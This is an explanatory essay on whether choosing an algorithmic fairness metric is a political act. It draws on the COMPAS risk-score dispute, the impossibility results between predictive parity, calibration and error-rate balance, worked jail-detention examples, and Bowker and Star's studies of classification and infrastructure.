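# Is the choice of a fairness metric a political act?

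## What a fairness metric is and what calling its choice political means

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a decision system treats groups or individuals and defines when that treatment counts as fair. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies rely on statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial, and researchers use these formulas to check the predictions for discrimination. A 2018 count listed twenty-one of them. One system can satisfy some and violate others, so someone has to choose, and critics argue that this choice is a political act. They mean several different things by that, and some are much easier to defend than others.

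### A risk score and the people with a stake in it

The usual example is COMPAS, a product of the US company Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Such tools draw on a defendant's criminal history, basic demographic facts and sometimes an interview. Courts use them, or consider using them, for decisions about bail and parole, and in some states about sentences. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a judge has many options before trial, including bail and supervised release, but that researchers usually reduce these to release or detain.

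Several parties have an interest in how the score works. A defendant wrongly rated high-risk can lose weeks of liberty and perhaps a job. The judge answers for mistakes in both detaining and releasing people. Local officials want fewer people in jail and no rise in crime, taxpayers fund the jail, and Northpointe wants to sell its product. Wong observes in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that possible victims of future offences could call a metric itself unfair if meeting it meant releasing more dangerous defendants, because the victims would carry a risk for the defendants' benefit.

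### The metrics, worked out on one table

Suppose a county scores 100 defendants from each of two groups and labels each person high or low risk. It then releases them all and records whom the police arrest again within two years.

| | Group A: new arrest | Group A: no new arrest | Group B: new arrest | Group B: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| Low risk | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |
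| Total | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

These counts are made up, but the totals are close to real ones. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed COMPAS scores for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of these, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here a new arrest. It is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score wrongly flagged as high risk. That is 18 of 50 in group A (36%) and 12 of 60 in group B (20%). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag as high risk. That is 8 of 50 in group A (16%) and 12 of 40 in group B (30%).

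Each of the main group metrics demands that some such quantity come out equal.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged as high risk | 60% | 40% | No |
| Error-rate balance (equalized odds) | False positive rate and false negative rate | 36% and 16% | 20% and 30% | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who have a new arrest | 70% | 70% | Yes |
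| Calibration within groups | Share with a new arrest at every score level | High 70%, low 20% | High 70%, low 20% | Yes |

Error-rate balance and predictive parity are calculated from the same four counts. Error-rate balance compares people with the same outcome, requiring both P(flag | no new arrest) and P(no flag | new arrest) to match across groups. Predictive parity compares people who were flagged, so P(new arrest | flag) must match. Mitchell and colleagues connect the two metrics to different viewpoints. People who know that they would not have offended will compare themselves with others like them, which is the comparison behind the false positive rate. A judge does not know the outcome when making the decision and has only the score to go on, so the judge naturally asks how often a high score proves right.

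Demographic parity ignores the outcome. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending and better suited to hiring or admissions. There are still reasons to consider it for predicting reoffending. The public can see how many people of each group a court detains, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if free. Arrest records may also measure crime less accurately for one group than for another.

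Calibration resembles predictive parity, and with only two score levels a calibrated score satisfies it. With ten levels a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, because the flagged members of one group may cluster at the top of the scale while those of the other sit just above the cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration, in which a score of 0.7 must also correspond to an observed risk of about 70% in each group. They want this because, if the same score meant different risks in different groups, a judge would have an incentive to treat two people with that score differently because of their group.

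Individual fairness drops the comparison of groups and requires that similar people receive similar treatment, which leaves somebody to define "similar".

### How the claim entered machine learning

In 2016 ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score biased against black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica had measured error-rate balance and Northpointe had measured predictive parity, and both had calculated correctly. No change to the score could have satisfied both metrics, because they conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, as Chouldechova proved.

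Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used this dispute as his example in a one-hour tutorial on 23 February 2018 at the fairness, accountability and transparency research conference now known as FAccT. The tutorial was in the "Translating to Social Science" track (FAccT, *Friday, February 23 Livestream*). In the abstract, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, Narayanan (2018) describes the definitions as "laden with values and politics" and sets two goals. The first was to explain the mathematics and values in each definition, so that policymakers could see what was at stake and computer scientists would stop looking for a single true definition. He thought that search fruitless because "technical considerations cannot adjudicate moral debates", and told the field to celebrate the growing number of definitions. The second goal was to give ethicists and philosophers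 a set of technical results that he compared to trolley problems, the thought experiments in which any available action harms someone.

A viewer's notes on the talk, *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), also record that the impossibility results apply to human decision-makers as much as to software, and that different stakeholders care about different metrics. Wong reports that judges and parole officers want a high-risk label to be right and race to have no direct effect on it, while defendants, especially those from minorities, want their chance of a wrong label to be no greater than anyone else's.

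Before Narayanan, *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), by Skirpan and Gorelick, raised the question of who gets to decide what is fair. Wong went furthest, arguing that algorithmic fairness is "first and foremost" a political issue and that democratic discussion should settle it.

### Four claims in one

The statement that choosing a metric is political bundles together four claims. A person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

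1. Facts and mathematics do not settle which metric to use.
2. Each metric carries value judgements.
3. Each metric shifts benefits and burdens between stakeholders.
4. Adopting one metric makes some views harder to voice.

The case for the claim about facts and mathematics starts from the proofs that some fairness metrics conflict. These proofs show which metrics cannot be satisfied together, but not which to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to handle the conflict. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the need to choose makes algorithmic fairness a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. Choices remain even after everyone agrees on a metric. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of whether to measure a gap by subtraction or by division. Suppose one employer hires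 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another, and a second employer hires 60% and 50%. Under a rule that allows gaps of up to five percentage points, the first employer passes and the second fails. Under a rule that requires the lower rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher, the results are reversed.

None of this makes the choice arbitrary. A statute might fix the metric, or the purpose of a decision might favour one so clearly that no reasonable person objects. Wong accepts that treating the choice as technical would be enough if there were no controversy over what fairness means and how it ranks against other goals. The argument therefore depends on how deeply people disagree in a given case, which no theorem can establish.

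The claim that metrics carry value judgements is the least disputed of the four. Mitchell and colleagues hold that any definition of fairness "necessarily encodes social goals in mathematical formalism", and Chouldechova, a statistician, calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Leben (2020) traces different sets of metrics to different moral principles, based on intentions, compensation, desert, consent or consequences. Declining to impose any metric still involves a value judgement. The usual default is a single cutoff for everyone, set to maximise some measure of overall benefit. Mitchell and colleagues show that the standard argument for this rule depends on the assumption, among others, that a given mistake does equal harm to whoever suffers it, so that refusing a loan for a degree counts the same as refusing one for a holiday home.

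Arithmetic can partly show whether metrics shift benefits and burdens. Chouldechova works through a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings the longest penalty the guidelines allow and a low-risk label the shortest. The gap in average penalty between two sets of defendants is then the difference between those penalties multiplied by the difference in how often each set is labelled high-risk. In the table, the false positive rate is 16 percentage points higher in group A than in group B. If a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, people in group A who had no new arrest serve 4.8 more days on average than those in group B. If the label instead brought counselling, as it may when a probation service uses scores to plan support, the same arithmetic would give group A more of the help.

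So the burden depends on the metric, how the score is used, and who is subject to the decision. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) models the welfare of those people separately from the aims of a regulator who judges how that welfare is spread across groups. Its model allows the same decision to hurt one group more than another. Groups can therefore suffer unequal harm even when their error rates are equal. A week in jail, for example, does more harm to someone with no savings.

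The claim that some views become harder to voice has the least support. Wong argues that treating fairness as a technical task encourages researchers to implement a given idea of fairness and discourages them from questioning it. This is plausible. The table above has no row for someone who thinks the county should send text reminders of court dates instead of detaining people, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that the metrics cannot be used to judge whether any of the available actions is acceptable. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, has since called the fairness frame too narrow and its depoliticization "a mirage". But the COMPAS dispute suggests that metrics can also encourage debate. ProPublica's metric gave critics a precise complaint to make in public, and Wong credits Northpointe's published defence of its own metric with improving public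 understanding. Whether metrics narrow or encourage debate is an empirical question, and an argument about what researchers are likely to ask does not settle it.

### Three senses of "political"

Part of the disagreement arises because "political" has several senses. First, a choice can be political because some people do better under it than they would under an alternative. Second, it can be political because it exercises authority over people who did not make it. Latanya Sweeney, who gave the keynote on the morning of Narayanan's tutorial, used this sense when she described technology designers as "the new policymakers" whom no one elected. Wong also appeals to it, through the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. Third, a choice can be political because it settles a dispute that could have gone another way, though the outcome may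 afterward look like plain good practice.

A choice of metric can be political in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose both groups in a county have the same counts as group B. The score then meets both predictive parity and error-rate balance. If the chief judge orders the county to use predictive parity, she exercises authority over defendants she never consulted, but no one's label changes and nobody gains or loses. Wong's statement that any choice of metric will "inevitably" favour some stakeholders is too strong for this case, though he grants that such cases are unrealistic. If the groups' base rates later diverge, the judge's order begins to determine who bears the errors, even though no one has made a new decision.

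The members of a small lending club might all agree on a fairness metric for loans among themselves. Their rule distributes advantages, but it binds only people who consented and settles no dispute. A researcher who picks a metric for a test on old court records sends no one to jail and governs no one. But if other researchers copy the test until it becomes the default, that choice has helped settle a dispute.

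It matters, then, which sense a critic means, and the distributive sense gets most of the attention. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, object to a similar habit in the philosophy of technology. In their reading of Langdon Winner, who asked whether artefacts have politics, the field has confined itself to separate devices and their immediate social effects. Counting only who gets flagged under each metric would narrow the question in the same way and leave out authority and closure.

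"Political" does not mean partisan in any of these senses. A civil rights lawyer and a conservative who distrusts the state's power to jail people could both favour equal false positive rates. It does not mean intended either. Calibration has long been a standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing, as Chouldechova notes, and a developer may simply follow that convention. Often even that is unnecessary, because a model trained on enough good data tends to be calibrated within groups without any effort to make it fair. A developer can therefore end up with calibration, and with unequal false positive rates, without having weighed the alternatives or wished to favour anyone.

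## Why the metrics conflict and who bears the cost of each

### The figures behind the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a test of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters flagged anyone with a medium or high score, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said those scores interest supervising agencies more than low scores do.

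| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants about twice as often as white defendants, and it missed a much larger share of the white defendants who were later arrested again. The gap in false positives grew to three to one when the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as a flag, so it does not depend on the low cutoff that some critics later objected to. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were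 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Northpointe objected to the choice of measure. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its preferred metric was predictive parity, which compares how often flagged defendants in each group are arrested again. In ProPublica's own tables, the rate was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. This small difference does not suggest harsher scoring of black defendants, because the flags were less reliable for white defendants. The low scores do not suggest it either. Among defendants COMPAS did not flag, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge who relied on the label alone would have slightly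 underestimated the recorded risk of the black defendants.

Manish Raghavan, who helped prove one of the impossibility results, notes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the two sides agreed on the data but disagreed about the right way to measure racial bias. Hamilton (2019) analyses the exchange as a conflict of discourse and lists the choice of which error to count as one of the strategies used in it.

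The percentages are approximate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year samples. But the conflict between the metrics does not depend on the exact figures.

### Why equal reliability produces unequal errors

One equation links the quantities in the dispute. Let p be a group's base rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then

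FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN will be arrested again. The score misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. If 60% of flags are correct, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who are not arrested again, and N cancels.

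If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p). Chouldechova therefore concludes that when base rates differ, a score that meets predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

In Broward County, the odds of rearrest, p / (1 − p), were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. That difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who were later rearrested and 52% of the white ones, which raised the ratio further. Its flags were slightly more often correct for black defendants, which lowered the ratio a little.

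A county that wants to change this has to give something up, and Chouldechova describes three options. The first two keep flags equally reliable. If the county also equalised false positive rates, she calculates that the false negative rate for black defendants would rise to about 70%, so the score would miss most of those it is supposed to find. If it equalised false negative rates instead, at the white rate of 48%, the false positive rate for black defendants would be 38%, still well above the white rate of 23%. The third option is to equalise both error rates and let reliability differ. With the white error rates applied to everyone, a flag would be right 70% of the time for black defendants and 59% of the time for white ones. Chouldechova thinks this option may be preferable in some cases, partly because tolerating even a small gap in reliability permits a wide range of error rates. The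 equation permits all these figures, but whether a particular score can reach them depends on how well it predicts.

There are two exceptions. If base rates are equal, the equation no longer requires unequal error rates, although a badly made score can still produce them. If no flag is wrong, PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. COMPAS is far from the second exception. It ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants correctly about 64% of the time by ProPublica's estimate and 68% by Northpointe's, where guessing would achieve 50%.

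Later in 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported that the disparity in error rates "arises inevitably from the test's design". This is true if the test is designed to keep its flags equally reliable across groups. A county that gives up this requirement can have equal error rates, so the disparity results from a decision about which metric to equalize.

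### The same conflict in the scores themselves

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores, before anyone sets a cutoff. Their first condition is that the scores meet their strict version of calibration within each group. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions correspond to equal false negative and false positive rates.

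The proof starts from calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. Over a whole group, therefore, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, and the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − y)

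If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can be satisfied only if the base rates are equal. Even then, the solution that always works is to give everyone the same score, which is little help.

The proof also explains why demographic parity conflicts with calibration. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. A court can still flag equal shares of both groups, but only by treating some people differently from others with the same score.

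Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can be met approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, though later studies have questioned how large the conflict is in practice. Better modelling does not remove the conflict, because the proof already assumes exact risk estimates for every combination of facts available to the system. The only technical remedy is information good enough to remove all uncertainty.

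Raghavan describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in which Richardson and colleagues cited the conflict between racial fairness metrics as a reason not to use risk scores in Philadelphia's bail system. The conflict is a reason to doubt any claim that a score is fair in every sense, but not a reason to prefer a judge's own predictions, because the same mathematical result applies to them. A court could avoid the conflict only if it stopped basing detention on predicted risk. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt recommends this, arguing that punishment should depend on what a person has done.

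Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by having software decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the cases it decides have equal base rates across groups, the software can satisfy every metric on them. But Raghavan points out that the conflict returns once the evaluation includes the person's decisions too.

### Who pays for each metric: a worked example

Suppose a county's risk score has three bands and is calibrated for two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In both groups, 10% of the people in the low band would reoffend if released, compared with 50% in the medium band and 80% in the high band.

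| | Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 300 | 700 |
| Medium | 50% | 400 | 200 |
| High | 80% | 300 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | | 470 | 250 |
| Would not reoffend | | 530 | 750 |

For simplicity, assume that the court detains everyone it flags and releases everyone else, that detention prevents the offence, and that the police record every offence.

The court begins with one cutoff for everyone and detains the medium and high bands, which include 70% of group A and 30% of group B. This prevents 620 offences and misses 100, which benefits possible victims and a judge who fears releasing the wrong person. It harms the 380 people detained who would not have reoffended. In group A, the court detains 260 of the 530 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 49%. In group B, it detains 120 of 750, or 16%.

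Under this arrangement, people with the same score fare equally well whichever group they are in. The gap arises because people in group A who would not reoffend are much more likely to have a medium score than their counterparts in the other group. Based on the facts available to the court, they look like people who would reoffend.

**Demographic parity.** The county now decides to detain the same share of each group, 30%. It keeps the cutoff for group B and detains only the high band in group A, so the court releases the 400 people in group A's medium band. Half of them gain their liberty and do not reoffend, so their release harms no one. The other 200 commit offences that harm victims and that the court has to answer for. Victims often live in the same community as the offender, so residents of group A's neighbourhoods may get both the benefit and the harm.

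Nothing changes for group B, but its members now have three grounds for complaint. Their false positive rate is 16%, compared with 11% in group A. Flags are correct 60% of the time in group B and 80% of the time in group A. In group B, 200 people with a 50% risk of reoffending remain in jail, while 400 people in group A with the same risk are free.

The county could also have reached demographic parity by detaining 400 people from group B's low band. That would have locked up 360 people who would not have reoffended in order to stop 40 who would. Both options satisfy the metric, so adopting it does not determine whether the court detains fewer people or more.

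**Error-rate balance.** Next, the county tries to equalise both error rates. If the court detains higher-risk people first within each group, and doesn't detain everyone or no one, the only pair of rates both groups can share is 36% false positives and 21% false negatives. To reach those rates, the court must choose some detainees by lot. In group A it detains everyone in the high band and 259 of the 400 people in the medium band. In group B it detains everyone in the medium and high bands and 164 of the 700 people in the low band. About 148 of those 164 would not have reoffended.

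The 141 members of group A's medium band who go free benefit from this policy. Most of the harm falls on group B, because only 42% of its flags are now correct. Compared with the single cutoff, the court wrongly detains 77 more people and misses 54 more offences. Since both kinds of error increase, no weighting of the two makes the policy better overall. Someone who supports it must think that equality between the groups justifies the extra errors. With a finer score, the county could move the two cutoffs instead of drawing lots, but it would still detain some people in group B while releasing people in group A who pose a greater risk.

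**A higher cutoff for everyone.** The county could detain only the high band in both groups. Flags would then be right 80% of the time in each group, which is exact predictive parity. The county would wrongly detain 80 people and miss 400 offences. That is fewer wrongful detentions than under any of the other policies, mainly because the court would detain fewer people overall. The false positive rate in group A would still be four times that in group B.

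| Policy | Detained (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Flags right (A, B) | Wrongly detained | Offences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, medium and high | 70%, 30% | 49%, 16% | 6%, 28% | 63%, 60% | 380 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 30%, 30% | 11%, 16% | 49%, 28% | 80%, 60% | 180 | 300 |
| Error-rate balance | 56%, 46% | 36%, 36% | 21%, 21% | 66%, 42% | 457 | 154 |
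| One cutoff, high only | 30%, 10% | 11%, 3% | 49%, 68% | 80%, 80% | 80 | 400 |

Where to put the cutoff depends on how bad it is to miss an offence compared with detaining someone needlessly. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the ratio is c, a court that wants to minimise total harm should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + c). At a ratio of 2.6, the cutoff is 28%, so the court would detain the medium and high bands. At 15, the cutoff is 6%, and the court would detain all 2,000 defendants, including the 1,000 with a 10% risk. A ratio that makes sense for deciding how closely to supervise someone on probation would be very hard to defend for jail. The choice of ratio can therefore matter more to defendants than the choice of fairness metric, and it is just as much a value judgement.

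The counts above are invented, but Chouldechova ran a similar exercise on the Broward County records, using Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges. Under one hypothetical policy, a flag brought the longest sentence in the range. Under another, the sentence rose gradually with the score. Under both, black defendants would have received longer sentences on average than white defendants, both among those who were arrested again and among those who were not. The exception was the most serious category of charge, which had too few cases to tell. Replacing a sharp cutoff with a sliding scale therefore does not remove this disparity.

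### The premise behind each preference

People who agree on all of these numbers can still prefer different metrics because they start from different premises. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the traits a decision-maker would like to judge from the measurements available. A college may care about intelligence but have only test scores. A parole board may care about a person's propensity to commit crime but have only a family history of crime. Nobody can observe the traits directly, so any claim that the decisions are fair depends on an assumption about how the measurements relate to the traits.

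Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how data relate to the trait being judged, and prove that each supports a different kind of fairness rule. The first, "what you see is what you get," is that people who are alike in the trait are also alike in the data, apart from small errors. Differences in the data then reflect real differences, so it is fair to treat people with similar data similarly and unfair to force equal results for groups. The second, "we're all equal," is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the trait, so a large difference between them in the data must be distortion. Forcing equal results then avoids discrimination, while taking the data at face value carries the distortion into the decisions.

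In an intermediate case, the groups really do differ, but the data exaggerate the difference. Friedler and colleagues show that both rules then fail. Requiring equal results is unfair to the group that truly does better, while treating the data as accurate favours that group too much. Many real disputes may be of this kind, which is a reason not to treat the two assumptions as the only options.

Demographic parity follows most naturally from the assumption that "we're all equal". Read as a factual claim, this means that the higher recorded risk in group A comes from the way the police record crime, and that a single cutoff jails people in group A for conduct that would have gone unnoticed in group B. The assumption can also be read as a moral claim. Someone may accept that the groups differ but hold that the court or college should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes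 from circumstances beyond people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings together because the mathematics is the same. An argument about politics needs to separate them, because proof that the records are accurate should change the mind of someone who holds the factual view but not the mind of someone who holds the moral one.

The case for calibration and predictive parity depends on a factual premise, that the records are good enough to act on, and a moral one, that a decision-maker should treat people according to the best available estimate of their risk, and so treat equal risks equally. According to Raghavan, specialists in risk assessment generally think a score should give accurate information and any correction for past injustice belongs elsewhere. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these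 measures that bears on fairness. Others object that a score trained on the results of past discrimination can be perfectly calibrated and still pass that discrimination on.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose argument Raghavan summarises, objects that calibration concerns what a court should believe, while fairness concerns what it does. She would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, since a difference may mean that the court gives one group's interests less weight. That inference needs care, because the ratios can differ even when the court applies the same standard of risk to everyone. Under the single cutoff in the worked example, the court wrongly detains 260 people in group A and misses 30, a ratio of almost nine to one, while in group B it wrongly detains 120 and misses 70, a ratio of less than two to one.

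Error-rate balance rests on a different moral premise, that people who would not reoffend have an equal claim not to be jailed by mistake, whatever other members of their group do. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, whom Raghavan quotes, says that the group with more errors is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The main objection is that unequal false positive rates do not prove unequal treatment, because a group's rate can change without any change in how the court treats anyone. If 200 more medium-risk defendants joined group B, its false positive rate under the first policy would rise from 16% to 26%, though the court would treat each of the original 1,000 as before. This objection does not answer Srebro, whose complaint is about who suffers when a court acts on uncertain predictions.

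Error-rate balance also depends on arrest records, which its supporters sometimes overlook. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing who did not reoffend, which in practice means who has no new arrest. Anyone who thinks arrests badly misrepresent crime in one group therefore has reason to distrust ProPublica's figures as well as Northpointe's. The same doubt is a reason to favour demographic parity, which does not use recorded outcomes.

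### Which premises evidence could test

Researchers can test the claim that the data are distorted. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that the verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on their scores as a measure of ability. Researchers can also test arrest data, and can calculate in advance how large the distortion would have to be. Suppose that two groups reoffend at the same rate and that the police never arrest the wrong person. To produce base rates of 47% and 25%, the police would have to catch reoffenders in group A 1.9 times as often as in group B. To produce Broward County's 51% and 39%, they would have to catch black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones. Researchers can look for a difference of that size, for example by comparing arrests with surveys in which victims describe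 offenders. Such a difference could exist because many crimes go unsolved. FBI figures that Chouldechova cites show that the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, but low overall clearance rates do not show that one group escapes arrest more often than another.

Such evidence is limited because a person's true propensity to offend can't be observed. A researcher who checks arrests against a victim survey is comparing two imperfect measurements and must assume something about the survey. Such evidence can still make "we're all equal" more or less plausible for a particular outcome and place, and help researchers roughly estimate the distortion.

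Some arguments for a metric also rest on predictions about behaviour. Hardt and colleagues, as Raghavan reports, argue that requiring equal error rates gives decision-makers a reason to collect better information about the groups for whom their predictions are poor. Researchers could check this by comparing agencies that adopt the requirement with similar ones that do not. If the information does not improve, anyone who supports equal error rates only for this reason no longer has grounds to support them.

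Evidence cannot settle other premises. Studies can estimate how many people lose their jobs after a week in jail and how much harm a burglary does, but not how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one burglary. Nor can they determine whether a defendant should be compared with people who have the same score, as supporters of calibration believe, or with people who would have behaved the same way, as supporters of error-rate balance believe.

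The moral reading of "we're all equal" is similar. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who asks when in a person's life society should equalize opportunities, and after what point it should hold people responsible for their own effort and choices. A college could learn from research how much of the gap between two groups' test scores comes from the schools they attended, but it would still have to decide whether to hold an eighteen-year-old applicant responsible for that part of the gap.

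## What classification and infrastructure studies say about standards

Historians and sociologists were studying how bureaucratic categories help some people and harm others long before anyone tested software for fairness. Their cases concern diseases, jobs and races, but their conclusions bear on the claim that adopting a metric makes some views harder to voice. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, argue that every standard and every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think this is unavoidable and not wrong in itself, but they call it an ethical choice, and therefore "not bad, but dangerous". Standards give some people advantages and make others suffer, and once a standard is in use, few people remember that it was chosen. Star (1998), in *Grounded Classification*, credits social critics with the view that the choice of categories reflects political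 choice and an often silent use of bureaucratic power.

Bowker and Star's claim covers every standard, but their book's examples support it unevenly. US immigration quotas favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe over people from Africa and South America, so the losers are easy to identify. Selecting students by standardised tests rewards some skills and makes others invisible. But Bowker and Star also include the victory of VHS over Betamax videotape, which they admit may seem ethically neutral, and they don't name anyone it silenced.

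### A standard built on a classification

Bowker and Star define a classification as a way of dividing up the world in space, time or both. A classification system is a set of boxes into which people sort things to do some kind of work. Ideally, the system follows consistent principles and everything fits in exactly one box. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these conditions. A standard is a set of agreed rules for producing things. More than one community uses it, it lasts, and it lets people in different places make their work fit together. Legal bodies often enforce standards, and changing one can be very expensive. The best standard does not always win, because an inferior one may have better marketing or the support of influential users.

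By this definition, a formula in a research paper becomes a standard only when vendors, courts and auditors in different places agree to use it. Even then it depends on a classification, because it compares people whom somebody has already sorted. Before a county can calculate a false positive rate, it has to assign each defendant to a group, decide what counts as a new arrest and choose which scores to call high.

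Two counties can therefore use the same formula and measure different things. ProPublica did not count missed court dates as reoffending, and a county that did could get different error rates for the same defendants. Bowker and Star describe a similar problem in medical records. One clerk thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out of a medical database, while another enters it as a routine procedure. Someone who later compiles statistics from their entries may be unable to tell that the clerks followed different rules.

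Critics can easily blame a metric for the effects of the classification. Suppose a defendant belongs to neither of the groups a county compares. Replacing predictive parity with error-rate balance would not help her, because neither formula counts her. It would not help someone who distrusts the arrest records either. To show that the choice of metric silences people, a critic needs a complaint that shows up under one metric but not another.

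### How a metric fades into the background

In this literature, infrastructure includes the standards, categories and routines that other work relies on, as well as pipes and cables. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) ask when something is infrastructure, rather than what infrastructure is, because the answer depends on who is using it. A cook relies on the water supply without thinking about it, while a plumber has to work on it. They studied software meant to connect about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked the software, but most had not signed on, and many turned to other internet tools. Although the design was well liked, the system could have become infrastructure only if the biologists had also made it part of their routine.

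They describe infrastructure as built into other arrangements, so people do not have to set it up again for each task. It extends beyond a single site and builds on what was there before. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a community, and people usually notice it only when it breaks.

A fairness metric could acquire most of these features in a few ordinary steps. Suppose a vendor of risk scores reports how often its flags are right in each group, because earlier test designers reported that figure. A county then requires the figure in its contract. An auditor who works for many counties adds it to a template, and a software company writes a function that prints "pass" if the gap between groups is under five percentage points. New analysts learn the function in their first week. Although nobody has decided that error rates are unimportant, an analyst who wants to report them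 must now write her own code, explain an unfamiliar number to her manager and justify work that the contract does not require.

In the chapter *Classification, Coding, and Coordination*, Bowker and Star write that technology can hide the arguments and uncertainties behind a decision, leaving values "frozen into codes, electronic thresholds". The five-point limit would be such a threshold. Bowker's method for recovering these decisions is infrastructural inversion, which means studying the background first and asking what depends on it. One of the book's examples is the convention that a concert lasts about three hours. Parking attendants, ticket takers and theatre rentals all depend on it, so an eight-hour piece is expensive to stage and composers seldom write one. A researcher could study a fairness metric the same way by finding out who chose the five points and how much work it would take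 to change them.

The comparison with physical infrastructure is weaker when it comes to breakdowns, because an unequal false positive rate, unlike a power cut, goes unnoticed until somebody counts. In Broward County, each wrongly flagged defendant knew of at most one case, and the disparity came to light only after reporters had obtained thousands of records. A poor choice of metric can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a broken bridge, which is a reason to take hidden defaults seriously. This is not evidence that any particular metric has become a hidden default; showing that would require a study of actual contracts, audit templates and software.

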